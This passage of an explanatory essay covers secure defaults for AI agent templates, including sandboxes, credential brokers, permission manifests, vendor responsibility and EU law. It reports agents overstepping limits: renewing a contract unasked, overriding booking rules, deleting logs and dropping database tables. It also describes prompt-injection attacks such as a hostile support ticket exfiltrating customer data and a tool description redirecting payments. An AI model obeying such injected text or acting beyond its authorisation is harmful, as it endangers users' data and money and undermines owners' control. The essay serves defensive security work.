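Giving an agent a separate identity helps only if the platform keeps checking what the agent may do. ASD illustrates this with a hypothetical support agent that receives broad access at start-up and uses a third-party scheduling component. An attacker takes over the component while the agent is still relying on stored permission decisions. The attacker can therefore use account-management functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. ASD recommends checking permission at every request to prevent this. If the owner withdraws access while the agent is running, the change then takes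 effect at the next request.

Read-only access requires restricting the agent's login as well as its tools. Suppose an agent's only tool reads tickets, but the login behind it can also delete them. If the agent gains a way to run commands, it can use the login directly to delete tickets, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token meant for web addresses.

An agent usually has to produce something, though, so it needs a place to write. NVIDIA's *Agent Blueprint Patterns*, part of the documentation for its Secure Agent Workspace, limits agents by default to searching, reading, summarising, drafting and proposing. The agent writes to its own branch or scratch space, and a person decides whether the result goes into the shared system. This review is asynchronous, so the agent can work overnight and the reviewer can look at its proposals in the morning.

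Egress rules can restrict more than addresses. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* describes a package that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox and can limit which programs contact an address and what kinds of requests they make. For example, only `git` may contact GitHub, so a script the agent has just written can't upload files there. A rule can also let an agent fetch pages but not post anything. The agent could still leak data by including it in the web address of a page it fetches, but only the operator of a permitted site would receive that data.

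CISA's advice on passwords applies to the gateway. A product should create a unique password for each installation or make the administrator choose one, and it should never ship with a password that every copy shares, like the sample token in E2B's guide. If the agent takes instructions from a messaging app, the template also needs a list of approved senders that is empty until the owner adds names.

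Keeping secrets away from an agent usually requires a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that holds the real keys. The agent sends its request without a key. The broker checks that the request belongs to the current task, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement with short-lived credentials, each limited to one task and kept out of the text the model sees. It also points out that stopping an agent doesn't cancel credentials it has already received, so the owner needs a way to revoke them too. Many existing tools would have to change. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 80% of 296 popular MCP servers read environment variables, where developers often put keys.

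ASD says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Its examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Because approval fatigue sets in quickly, the list should be short and each request should be easy to judge. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination, because they learn little from the name of a familiar service.

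ASD also gives an example of why agents shouldn't control logs. An agent that installs software updates has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. If the agent's identity couldn't write to the logs, the patch would go ahead and the deletion would fail. ASD would hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. OpenAI adds that a useful record connects the person who started the task with the agent, the action, its destination and the result. It also says companies should remove sensitive text where they can.

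Limits on steps and spending wouldn't have protected PocketOS, whose agent did its damage with a single request. Expiry dates are more useful against forgotten agents, such as the dormant ones that Arrakis found outsiders could start. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that agents can keep their access if an organisation doesn't decommission them in time. An expiry date should therefore revoke the agent's credentials as well as stop its program.

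The last setting determines what happens when a protection is missing. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Version and Verify Security Configurations* (2026), NemoClaw checks at every launch that its package of settings is genuine, and stops before creating a sandbox if the check fails. By default, Claude Code runs commands even when its sandbox can't start. NemoClaw isn't consistent either, because it applies Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts access to files, only on a "best-effort basis". On a computer that doesn't support Landlock, an agent may start with weaker file protection than its owner expects.

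### A support-ticket template, before and after

Suppose a company wants an agent that reads support tickets and drafts replies for its staff to check and send. The settings below are invented and simplified, and don't follow any product's format. In the original template, the author chose whatever would work immediately:

```yaml
identity: shared-admin-role
permissions: "*"
tools: all                  # includes shell, email and customer records
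commands_run_on: host
outgoing_traffic: any
listen_on: 0.0.0.0
login: none
secrets: .env               # a text file in the agent's folder
approval_for: none
logs: agent.log             # in the same folder
limits: none
if_check_fails: continue
```

The revised template does the same job:

```yaml
identity: support-draft-agent
permissions:
  - read: current-ticket
  - read: public-help-articles
  - create: draft-for-current-ticket
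tools: [read_ticket, search_help, save_draft]
commands_run_on: sandbox
outgoing_traffic: [helpdesk.example.com, model-gateway]
listen_on: 127.0.0.1
login: random-token-created-at-setup
secrets: credential-broker
approval_for: [send, change, delete, pay]   # covers tools added later
logs: separate-account, append-only
limits:
  steps_per_ticket: 15
  minutes_per_ticket: 5
  dollars_per_day: 10
  expires_after_days: 90
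if_check_fails: stop
```

Suppose a stranger submits a ticket with a hidden instruction to look up fifty other customers and send their addresses to an outside account. If the model follows the instruction under the original template, the agent searches the customer records and emails the result without anyone seeing the message first. The agent could also delete the ticket and its own log.

Under the revised template, the agent has no tool for searching customers or sending email. The most important line is probably `read: current-ticket`. The runtime, not the model, identifies the current ticket to the broker, which rejects requests for any other. If the permission covered the whole queue, the agent could copy other customers' details into its draft, and the only remaining protection would be a busy employee who might press "send" without noticing. OpenAI makes a related point about a nearly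 identical agent, that approval can control whether a message is sent but can't undo the reading of sensitive data.

OpenAI's guide has a useful measure for comparing the two versions. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most serious thing an agent can do before a person or an independent control has to make another decision. In the original template, that is sending out or deleting the company's customer records, while in the revised one it is saving a misleading draft, which might promise a refund or link to a fraudulent site.

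Drafts should also be plain text. If the help desk displayed images in them, a hostile ticket could get the agent to include an image whose web address contained details from the conversation. When an employee opened the draft, their browser would send those details to the attacker. The agent's egress rules wouldn't prevent this because they don't apply to the employee's browser.

The narrow version takes more work to build. Many help-desk services probably can't issue a login limited to a single ticket. According to Crane, Railway's tokens similarly couldn't be limited to domain changes. In that case, the broker would hold a broader login and enforce the restriction itself. The template's author has to write and test this code, but only once for everyone who uses the template.

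### Granting one more power

After a few weeks, the company notices that many customers ask where their parcels are. The owner wants the agent to look up delivery dates, and can add this without loosening anything else:

1. The owner writes down the new power in one sentence: the agent may read the delivery status of orders placed by the customer who wrote the current ticket.
2. The owner adds one tool, `get_delivery_status`, which accepts an order number and returns only a status and a date.
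3. The owner adds a matching read permission to the agent's identity, and the broker checks that the order belongs to the customer.
4. The owner adds the order system to the permitted addresses, for reading only. In NemoClaw, this takes one command:

   `openshell policy update support-drafts --add-endpoint orders.example.com:443:read-only:rest:enforce`

5. The owner submits an ordinary ticket and a hostile one that asks about somebody else's order. The ordinary ticket should produce a date in the draft. The hostile ticket should fail at the broker and leave a record in the log.
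6. The owner sets a date on which the permission ends unless someone renews it.

Letting the agent send replies by itself would be a much bigger change, even though it might also take only one tool and one permission. A mistake in the ownership check is tolerable while an employee reads every draft, but once the agent sends its own replies, the same mistake would give a stranger another customer's delivery details. OpenAI therefore recommends reviewing an agent's powers together as well as individually. NVIDIA sets a similar limit on its issue-triage assistant, which can analyse tickets and propose actions but needs a person's review before it changes a ticket's status or assigns it.

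### How closed NemoClaw's defaults are

Unlike the Secure Agent Workspace document, which describes patterns to build, NemoClaw is software people can install, so it shows which compromises a vendor makes in practice. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* still described the software as an early preview.

NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026) lists what NemoClaw sets up automatically. The agent can write only to its own folder and a temporary one, and its requests to the model go through a gateway outside the sandbox. A baseline policy allows connections only to a short list of addresses. When the agent tries any other address, the gateway blocks the request and shows the operator the address and the program that made the request. The operator can then allow the address, but has to decide without seeing the data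 the agent wants to send.

NVIDIA calls this policy "deny-by-default", but the set-up process adds permitted sites. As of July, NVIDIA's *Network Policies* listed three tiers, with the middle one, "Balanced", as the default. It allows downloads from npm, PyPI, Homebrew and Hugging Face, which supply software packages and AI models. NVIDIA's documentation warns that packages from the first three may contain malicious code. For npm, the gateway checks the address and the program but not the contents of requests, so data can also leave in those requests. The default is reasonable for a coding agent, which would be of little use without packages. A support agent doesn't need any of these sites, so its owner should choose the "Restricted" tier.

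NVIDIA has tightened the baseline. In April, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) listed GitHub, Telegram and Anthropic's model service among the permitted addresses. By July, users had to add GitHub and messaging apps themselves, and no tier let Claude Code contact Anthropic directly from the sandbox. The baseline in version 0.0.12 had also let Claude Code contact `statsig.anthropic.com` and `sentry.io`, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*.

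The documentation is also close to what CISA calls a loosening guide, though NVIDIA doesn't use the term. For each network control, it gives the default, what the user can change, the risk of relaxing it and a recommendation. In May, for instance, the entry on approving new addresses warned that an approval lasted until the user destroyed and rebuilt the sandbox. The July edition says an approval lasts for the session, so NVIDIA may have shortened the approval period.

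NVIDIA has given conflicting accounts of whether OpenClaw's settings folder is writable by default. In May, its documentation described the folder as writable, so that the agent could install skills and manage its own configuration. In June, NVIDIA (2026) described it as immutable and claimed that even an agent under an attacker's influence couldn't relax its own policy. That claim is plausible for the network policy, which the gateway enforces from outside the sandbox. But if the May description still holds, a prompt injection could change OpenClaw's own settings, the risk that Eykholt and colleagues raised. The agent's commands could also read the gateway's access token, which NemoClaw deliberately made available inside the sandbox.

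NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* explains that NemoClaw leaves prompt injection detection to OpenClaw, which looks for typical phrases. An attacker can presumably avoid these phrases, so users depend mainly on the sandbox and the network rules to limit the damage.

### AgentBound's permission lists for MCP servers

NVIDIA and OpenAI give no test results for their designs in these documents, but Bühler and colleagues tested theirs, AgentBound, which restricts MCP servers. An MCP server often runs on the user's own computer with all the rights of the agent that started it, so a server that only needs to look up places on a map can read the user's SSH keys.

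AgentBound gives each server a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs. The idea comes from Android, where an app has to declare that it uses the camera or the internet. Before starting the server, AgentBound prompts the user to approve specific permissions within those kinds, such as reading one folder and contacting one website. It then runs the server in a Docker container that has only the approved access. If the server requests a kind of access that isn't in its manifest, AgentBound stops it.

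Writing manifests for thousands of existing servers by hand would take a long time, so Bühler and colleagues had language models do it. They chose the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a public directory and were able to download 296. For each server, a small model read the code and produced five drafts, which a larger model combined. Generating the manifests in two permission vocabularies cost $99.25 in total, which suggests that vendors could afford to do the same.

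The headline accuracy figure of 80.9% is based on only 21 developer verdicts, 17 of them favourable. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and asked whether they were correct, but about three-quarters didn't reply and 4 were still discussing the question. Developers who reply to such a request may also differ from those who ignore it.

The generated manifests may have left out permissions that some servers need. The researchers report that nothing was missing, but they base this on no developer having mentioned a missing permission. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers and compared them with the generated ones. The versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.5%, but this counts every permission that a server doesn't need and the manifest rightly omits. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest had left out a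 permission that the researcher included. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely.

Leaving out a permission is the safer error here, because users would notice a missing permission but probably not one of the 6 unnecessary ones. A generated manifest is therefore a good first draft, but the template's author still has to run the server and check the list of permissions.

To test AgentBound's security, Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server designed to steal an SSH key. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it, and with the full sandbox it couldn't read the key. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight and some of the attacks in a ninth, which combined several methods.

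For example, AgentBound stopped a map server whose code secretly replaced the address of Google Maps with an attacker's. The container allowed connections only to Google's address, so the request failed. One of the five servers AgentBound didn't stop was a database tool open to malicious queries. The tool needed the database for its normal work, so the attack used only permitted access.

These results may somewhat overstate AgentBound's protection. For ten of the servers, the researchers wrote the manifests by hand during the tests, when they could already see the attacks in the code. An ordinary user might approve access to more folders and websites. The container also downloads and installs the server before the network restrictions begin, so a malicious installation script could apparently send out anything the container already holds.

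The delay was small, averaging 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on Linux for reading a file or fetching a page. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 320 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 180 to 430 on Linux, but this happens once per session. Bühler and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks failed because a manifest was too strict. Such failures would matter more to most users than the delay.

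### Do strict defaults make agents useless?

One objection to a closed default is that it removes the reason for having an agent. AWS supports this objection by describing OpenClaw in its sandbox as little more than a basic chatbot. OpenAI also concedes part of it, warning that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less supervised tools. For example, a developer who gives up on a company's restricted agent may install an unrestricted one at home and copy the code there.

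The objection is weak for templates with a specific purpose. The support agent can do its whole job from the first launch because its author knew what that job was. A vendor can offer several such templates, or ask during set-up what the agent is for and choose the settings accordingly.

The objection is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, whose author can't predict which sites and files it will need. Asking the user before each new address is still less of a burden than asking before each command, because the agent asks less often as the list of approved addresses grows. But this doesn't help much with a web research agent, since nearly every task takes it to new sites.

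Such an agent can instead be made safe by removing one part of the "lethal trifecta" that NVIDIA's patterns refer to: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent needs all three to leak secrets to an attacker. A research agent can therefore have wide access to the web if it has no private files or logins, and the support agent can read private tickets because it can contact only two addresses. An assistant with email, files and unrestricted browsing would have all three, so its vendor would have to leave some features off until the user turns them on. That would make the assistant less convenient at first launch, and no one seems to have measured how many users would accept this.

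### Permitted access can still do harm

Even with all ten settings in place, an agent can misuse the access its job requires. One of the servers that AgentBound failed to stop told the time. Its description, which the model reads, contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments to another account. The time server did nothing that its manifest forbade. The agent made the payment through a separate wallet tool it was allowed to use, so a sandbox around either tool would have detected only normal activity.

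An agent can take unauthorised actions without an attacker's involvement. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a reported Australian case in which a user asked an assistant to book gym classes, and it changed the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The article doesn't explain how the assistant was able to make these changes.

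The service that receives the request can often prevent this kind of harm better than the agent's template can. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A payment system can refuse transfers to accounts it hasn't seen before, and a booking system can stop one customer from removing another. A template's author can't add these rules to other companies' services, but can keep the agent's login from reaching services that lack them.

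## Who is responsible for a template's defaults

A template's author can prevent an agent's login from accessing services it doesn't need, but vendors and security researchers disagree about whether the author must do so. They often agree on the facts. AWS, for instance, didn't contest Unit 42's findings about the AgentCore toolkit's automatic role, but replied that nobody should use that role in production.

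### The vendors' case

Cloud providers split security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. In AWS's version, the company protects the data centres, the hardware and the software behind its services, and the customer protects whatever it puts there, including data, identities and permissions. An execution role in a customer's account is the customer's responsibility, even if AWS's own toolkit wrote it. Google's advice that customers bring their own service account is based on a similar division.

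The best argument for this division is that the customer knows what the account contains and what the agent is for, and the toolkit's author can't know either in advance. In the invented company with 12 agents, the AgentCore role reaches 57 resources. In a new account with one agent and nothing else, it reaches little beyond that agent's own resources, so the wildcards do almost no harm.

A stricter template could also backfire. If the first launch fails with a permission error, an impatient developer may get past it by attaching an administrator role, which is broader than the role the vendor would have shipped. And if vendors were held responsible for every production use of an example, they would probably publish fewer examples. Developers would then copy from strangers, whose templates can be worse, as the MongoDB images on Docker Hub show.

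Vendors can also point out that they gave a warning. If a developer reads that a role is for testing and deploys it anyway, that is the developer's decision, and the vendor could not have prevented it.

### The critics' case

Critics reply that developers copy a template into production because it works. The prototype keeps running when it gets its first real customer, so nothing prompts anyone to reread the documentation. Some users may also take the template's settings as the vendor's advice, as many employees did with their default savings rate.

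Critics also argue that one change by the vendor protects more customers than leaving each customer to make the change. Suppose 5,000 companies use a template with a wildcard role. The vendor would need 400 hours to write and test a narrower role, while each company would need 3 hours to do this for itself. If 40% of the companies do so, they spend 6,000 hours in total, and the other 3,000 companies keep the wildcard role. If the vendor does the work, all 5,000 start with the narrower role.

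The narrow role will also block some legitimate work. In this example, the vendor's change saves time overall if the average company spends less than about 67 minutes on extra permission requests. Above that, the change takes more hours than the customers' own efforts would have, but it still protects 3,000 companies that would otherwise have done nothing. The numbers are invented, and a real vendor would have to measure how often the narrow role blocks legitimate work.

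The vendor knows more about some permissions than others. The AgentCore toolkit creates the agent's image repository and memory store, so it could name both in the role instead of using wildcards. AWS's documentation even contained the narrower line for the repository. Ignorance of the customer's plans therefore can't explain those two wildcards, though it is a much better explanation for role manager's power-user policy where the role runs customers' own code. A fair division would make the vendor responsible for permissions on whatever the template creates, and the customer for permissions on whatever the customer connects later.

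Several parties can also handle a template before it reaches users. E2B's guide, for example, opened OpenClaw's local-only gateway to other machines, so E2B was in the best position to prevent that exposure. If a packager keeps an unsafe setting from the original developers, the two share the responsibility. A fix by the developers would reach every packager who keeps their defaults.

### A weakness without a number

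Even when everyone agrees that a default is unsafe, the usual process for fixing software may not apply. The CVE program gives each publicly disclosed product flaw an identifier. A company's scanner matches the identifier to the affected versions on its machines, the vendor releases a fixed version, and the security team installs it and checks the result. Repair deadlines often depend on the identifier too. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, which sets those deadlines for US federal agencies, lists only flaws that have one.

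A permissive default that works as its maker intended may have no faulty version and no patch. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) argue in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* that security teams need another kind of record for such cases. They propose the term "agentic posture vulnerability" for a lasting combination of permissions and missing controls around an agent.

The example comes from a real but unnamed company. Three developers on one team had turned off command approvals because the prompts slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials for the production database. During ordinary debugging, two of their agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a whole table, on production systems. Both were temporary tables the developers had recently made and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing.

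The company didn't treat the deletions as security incidents, because the developers had authorised the work and no harm followed. But nothing in the set-up distinguished a temporary table from a critical one. If a security team reviews each deletion and closes the case, the exposure remains, and the next task might trigger it through a different command. Salomon and colleagues would keep a single record open until someone changes the underlying access or formally accepts the risk for a fixed period. Here they recommend read-only access to production by default, with temporary extra rights and a separate authorisation before any change to a table's structure. The team would have to retest all three developers' set-ups before closing the record.

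An agent's set-up qualifies for such a record if it meets four conditions. The AgentCore role, in the invented company of 12 agents, appears to meet them all:

| Condition | The support agent with the toolkit's role |
|---|---|
| The combination lasts beyond one event | The role stays until the owner replaces it |
| It applies to an expected kind of task | The agent answers customers every day |
| The agent can cause a serious effect | It can read the finance agent's conversations |
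| The effect exceeds the task, lacks a required check or can't be traced | Answering customers doesn't require those conversations |

The third condition would probably not hold in an account with only one agent. The same role can therefore be a vulnerability in one account and harmless in another, so it is better tracked in each customer's own records than under an identifier for the product.

A permissive default can get a CVE number. Salomon and colleagues mention CVE-2025-55284, which affected Claude Code before version 1.0.4. Anthropic's advisory for it is titled "Permissive default allowlist enables unauthorized file read and network exfiltration", and it appears to describe the flaw behind the `ping` attack. The allowlist broke Claude Code's rule about asking before it sends data out, and a new version could fix it. AWS, by contrast, never promised that the toolkit's role would isolate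 agents from each other. Whether a default counts as a defect therefore depends partly on what the vendor says the product should do, and labeling a broad role "for development" makes it easier to argue that the role works correctly.

An identifier wouldn't be enough for cloud roles anyway, because a company could update the AgentCore toolkit on every laptop and still have agents running under the old role. Its scanner would report the current version and find nothing wrong.

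A drawback of the proposed record is that it leaves the work to the customer. If 1,000 companies launch the same template, each must discover the same exposure separately. The vendor would save them most of that effort by publishing a notice that lists the affected template versions and includes a command to find old roles. This wouldn't require anyone to call the default a bug.

The paper doesn't show how common such exposures are or that the new record shortens them. Salomon and colleagues present faster repairs and several other expected benefits as hypotheses for others to test. The company's evidence is confidential, so nobody can check the example. All three researchers work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents. Their argument about missing identifiers doesn't depend on the example, though, since AWS and Google also responded to Unit 42 with new documentation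 instead of a patch.

### The European Union's clause on secure defaults

European law will soon require some suppliers to provide secure defaults, whether or not a CVE number has been assigned. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software together with any remote processing it needs. Where applicable, and based on a risk assessment, manufacturers must supply these products "with a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state.

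The clause exempts only tailor-made products whose manufacturer and business customer have agreed otherwise. A template that thousands of unrelated users launch isn't tailor-made, and a warning in its documentation doesn't count as an agreement. The Act also requires manufacturers to assess the risks of both intended and reasonably foreseeable use. It is foreseeable that developers will move prototypes into production, so the label "for development only" may be a weak defence.

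A neighbouring clause requires manufacturers to make security updates possible, with automatic installation on by default where applicable and an easy way to turn it off. If the Act covers the OpenClaw blueprint on Lightsail, AWS would have to justify an image that starts with dozens of security updates pending and no mechanism to install them automatically.

Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, a date that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave in late November 2026. Breaching the essential requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Products already on the market by that date are exempt from the requirements unless their makers substantially modify them later. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's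 guidance, a software update can count as such a modification if it significantly alters the security risk. Agent products change so often that few are likely to keep the exemption for long.

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, including those affecting older products. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition seems broad enough to include an unsafe default, so a vendor might have to report attacks that exploit one even if it has no CVE number.

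### Which templates the Act reaches

The Act applies to products and generally not to services. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) describes a range from installed software, such as operating systems, to applications that people use over the internet without installing them. Agent templates fall at various points in between. The table applies the Act's text and Orrick's summary to these templates. The middle column is an inference, and no court has ruled on any of these cases.

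| Template | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial coding agent installed on a laptop | In scope, along with the maker's own model service | The user runs the program, and it can't work without that service |
| Free toolkit that deploys agents to its maker's cloud | Probably in scope | The developer downloads it, and the maker earns money from the cloud service |
| Cloud blueprint | Unclear | The customer operates the software, but on the provider's machine |
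| Hosted agent platform | Usually outside | The provider runs the software |
| Free open-source agent | Outside the main duties if nobody monetises it | Its makers don't supply it commercially |

The cloud blueprint is the hardest case. Orrick explains that a supplier has to provide the software so that users can operate it "on their side". A Lightsail customer gets a copy of OpenClaw, logs in as its administrator and can change any file, which resembles installing a product. AWS could argue that renting out a server with software already on it is a cloud service. OpenClaw is free, but free software can still count as commercial when a company uses it to sell something else, and AWS charges for the server.

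If the blueprint is a product, AWS may be responsible for its settings even though it didn't write OpenClaw. According to Orrick, variants of a program with different configurations count as distinct products, and a company that assembles components into a new product becomes its manufacturer. The party that packaged the template would then be responsible for its defaults, as the E2B example also suggests it should be.

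Toolkits raise a different problem. AgentCore's toolkit is a downloaded program, but it creates a role with wildcard permissions in the customer's cloud account. The text doesn't specify whether that role counts as part of the toolkit. A regulator could treat it as part of the toolkit's default configuration, since the toolkit writes it automatically, but AWS could argue that it belongs to the cloud service.

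The Act probably doesn't cover Google's shared service agent, because Google runs the whole platform. A separate directive, NIS2, applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers. It concerns how a provider manages its own security risks, and has no equivalent clause on the settings a customer receives.

Free open-source software is mostly exempt from the main duties. Orrick lists these signs of commercial supply: charging for the software, using it to monetise something else, and demanding personal data for unrelated purposes. Selling optional support separately or adding a donation link doesn't make the supply commercial. An organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use becomes an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and faces no fines. An individual who publishes an example agent for free has no duties, even if other people copy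 it thousands of times.

The European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 doesn't resolve all of this, and the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* that it isn't binding. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains in *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* that the guidance leaves three matters open: whether incidental support makes an organisation a steward, how the Act and NIS2 overlap for cloud services, and when manufacturers can reuse risk assessments and other documents across a family of products.

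Nobody has yet defined a secure default for an agent under the Act either. According to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*, the harmonised standards that manufacturers could use to demonstrate compliance weren't available in autumn 2026. Makers of products outside the Act's "important" and "critical" categories can assess their own compliance, so a vendor might decide that a sandbox makes up for unrestricted shell approval. That view would be defensible for OpenClaw on Lightsail, at least until the user turns the sandbox off. However, Orrick notes that under the Act a manufacturer can't base the risk assessment on its own risk tolerance or on cost.

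### The UK's rule on one default

Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has banned makers of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras and routers, from shipping them with a universal default password. Each device must have its own password, or the user must choose one. Manufacturers also can't use passwords that follow a simple counting pattern or that can be guessed from public information.

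This rule applies to connected devices and not to software alone, so it doesn't cover an agent on a rented server. It is a useful precedent because an inspector can check compliance by comparing a few devices, without knowing how their owners will use them. But an inspector can't judge whether an agent's role follows least privilege without knowing the agent's task.

A rule like the British one would suit some agent defaults. A regulator could forbid a shared sample token, a public gateway without authentication, or a wildcard permission on a type of resource that the template creates for itself. An inspector could test for each by launching the template. E2B's guide would fail the token test if its sample token still works, and Mage AI's old installation package would have failed the gateway test. Such a narrow rule wouldn't cover broad roles for unknown code or approval gates that users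 turn off.

### Standards written mostly for the user

Voluntary standards could fill in what the law leaves vague, but most current work on agent security covers how organisations can control agents they already have. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) were still gathering views in early 2026. In January, CAISI issued the request for information on agent security that AWS answered with its four principles. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a draft concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Neither document sets requirements for templates.

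The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, has a companion guide that applies its existing CIS Controls to agents. The Controls are safeguards for organisations defending their own systems, and they already include managing the default accounts on purchased equipment and software. This is good advice for a company with a security team, but it makes the customer responsible for fixing unsafe defaults.

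OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) is more relevant to suppliers because it is also written for people who build agents. Its entries include misuse of tools and abuse of identities and privileges. An insecure default could contribute to either, but it has no entry of its own, and a list of risks doesn't specify what value a template's author should choose.

| Work | Mainly for | What it asks of a template's supplier |
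|---|---|---|
| CISA's Secure by Design guidance | Supplier | Safe settings on delivery, though not specifically for agents |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 | User, with some advice for designers | Safe behaviour when the agent is uncertain or something fails |
| NIST and CAISI, early 2026 | Both | Nothing yet |
| CIS companion guide | User | Nothing directly |
| OWASP's agentic list | Both | Attention to the risks, without specific settings |
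| Agent Baseline, draft of July 2026 | Builders and operators | Six outcomes, including limits on what an agent can do |
| Blueprint Alliance, September 2026 | User | Nothing about the settings its members ship |

Salomon and colleagues say the controls in Agent Baseline, a draft framework, can prevent or fix the exposures they describe. These include tying permission to a task and issuing credentials only when needed. A supplier could build a template that meets these controls, but the draft describes intended results, and whoever applies it chooses the settings.

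Experts seem to think that the management of agents' permissions still needs work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other fields what would most improve AI security. A framework for managing and auditing agents' permissions ranked third in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents. The paper discloses that two of the organisations behind the study sell services that its recommendations could promote, and RAND therefore arranged an independent review.

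### An alliance that includes the suppliers

On 22 September 2026, twelve companies announced the Blueprint Alliance, which intends to develop a shared, open design for securing agents. Okta, which sells identity management, leads the alliance, and the other founders include AWS, Google Cloud, Docker and Salesforce. According to Okta's *Industry Leaders Form the Blueprint Alliance to Advance a Shared Architecture* (2026), the members agree that every agent should have its own identity and that access should be "scoped to the task" instead of permanent. They also want companies to be able to trace delegated access, monitor agents continuously and contain them immediately.

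AWS and Google Cloud supply templates themselves, and some of their defaults don't meet these principles. Google's shared service agent gives several agents one identity. Six weeks before the announcement, AWS introduced role manager, whose power-user policy grants about the broadest access a default role can have without including administration, rather than only the access a task needs. Both companies sell better options, including Google's separate agent identities, but customers have to choose them.

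The founding announcement doesn't commit any member to change what it ships. It describes the design as a governance layer for agents that are already deployed, and the members promise to exchange warning signals between their products and publish examples of how those products work together. Such signals could help a company stop a compromised agent quickly, but only after the agent has started with whatever role its template supplied. SC Media's *Okta* reports that no developer of leading AI models was among the founders, though an Okta executive hinted that at least one might join. OpenAI and Anthropic set the defaults of two of the most widely used coding agents, so their absence leaves out much of what happens on developers' laptops.

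The Cyber Resilience Act lets any organisation demand stricter security than the legal minimum when it buys a product. A bank or ministry could therefore require in its contract that automatically created roles name the resources they can access, without waiting for the alliance or for December 2027. Someone who launches a free template has no contract to negotiate, and gets better protection only if the supplier changes the default, either on its own initiative or because a large customer persuades it to.
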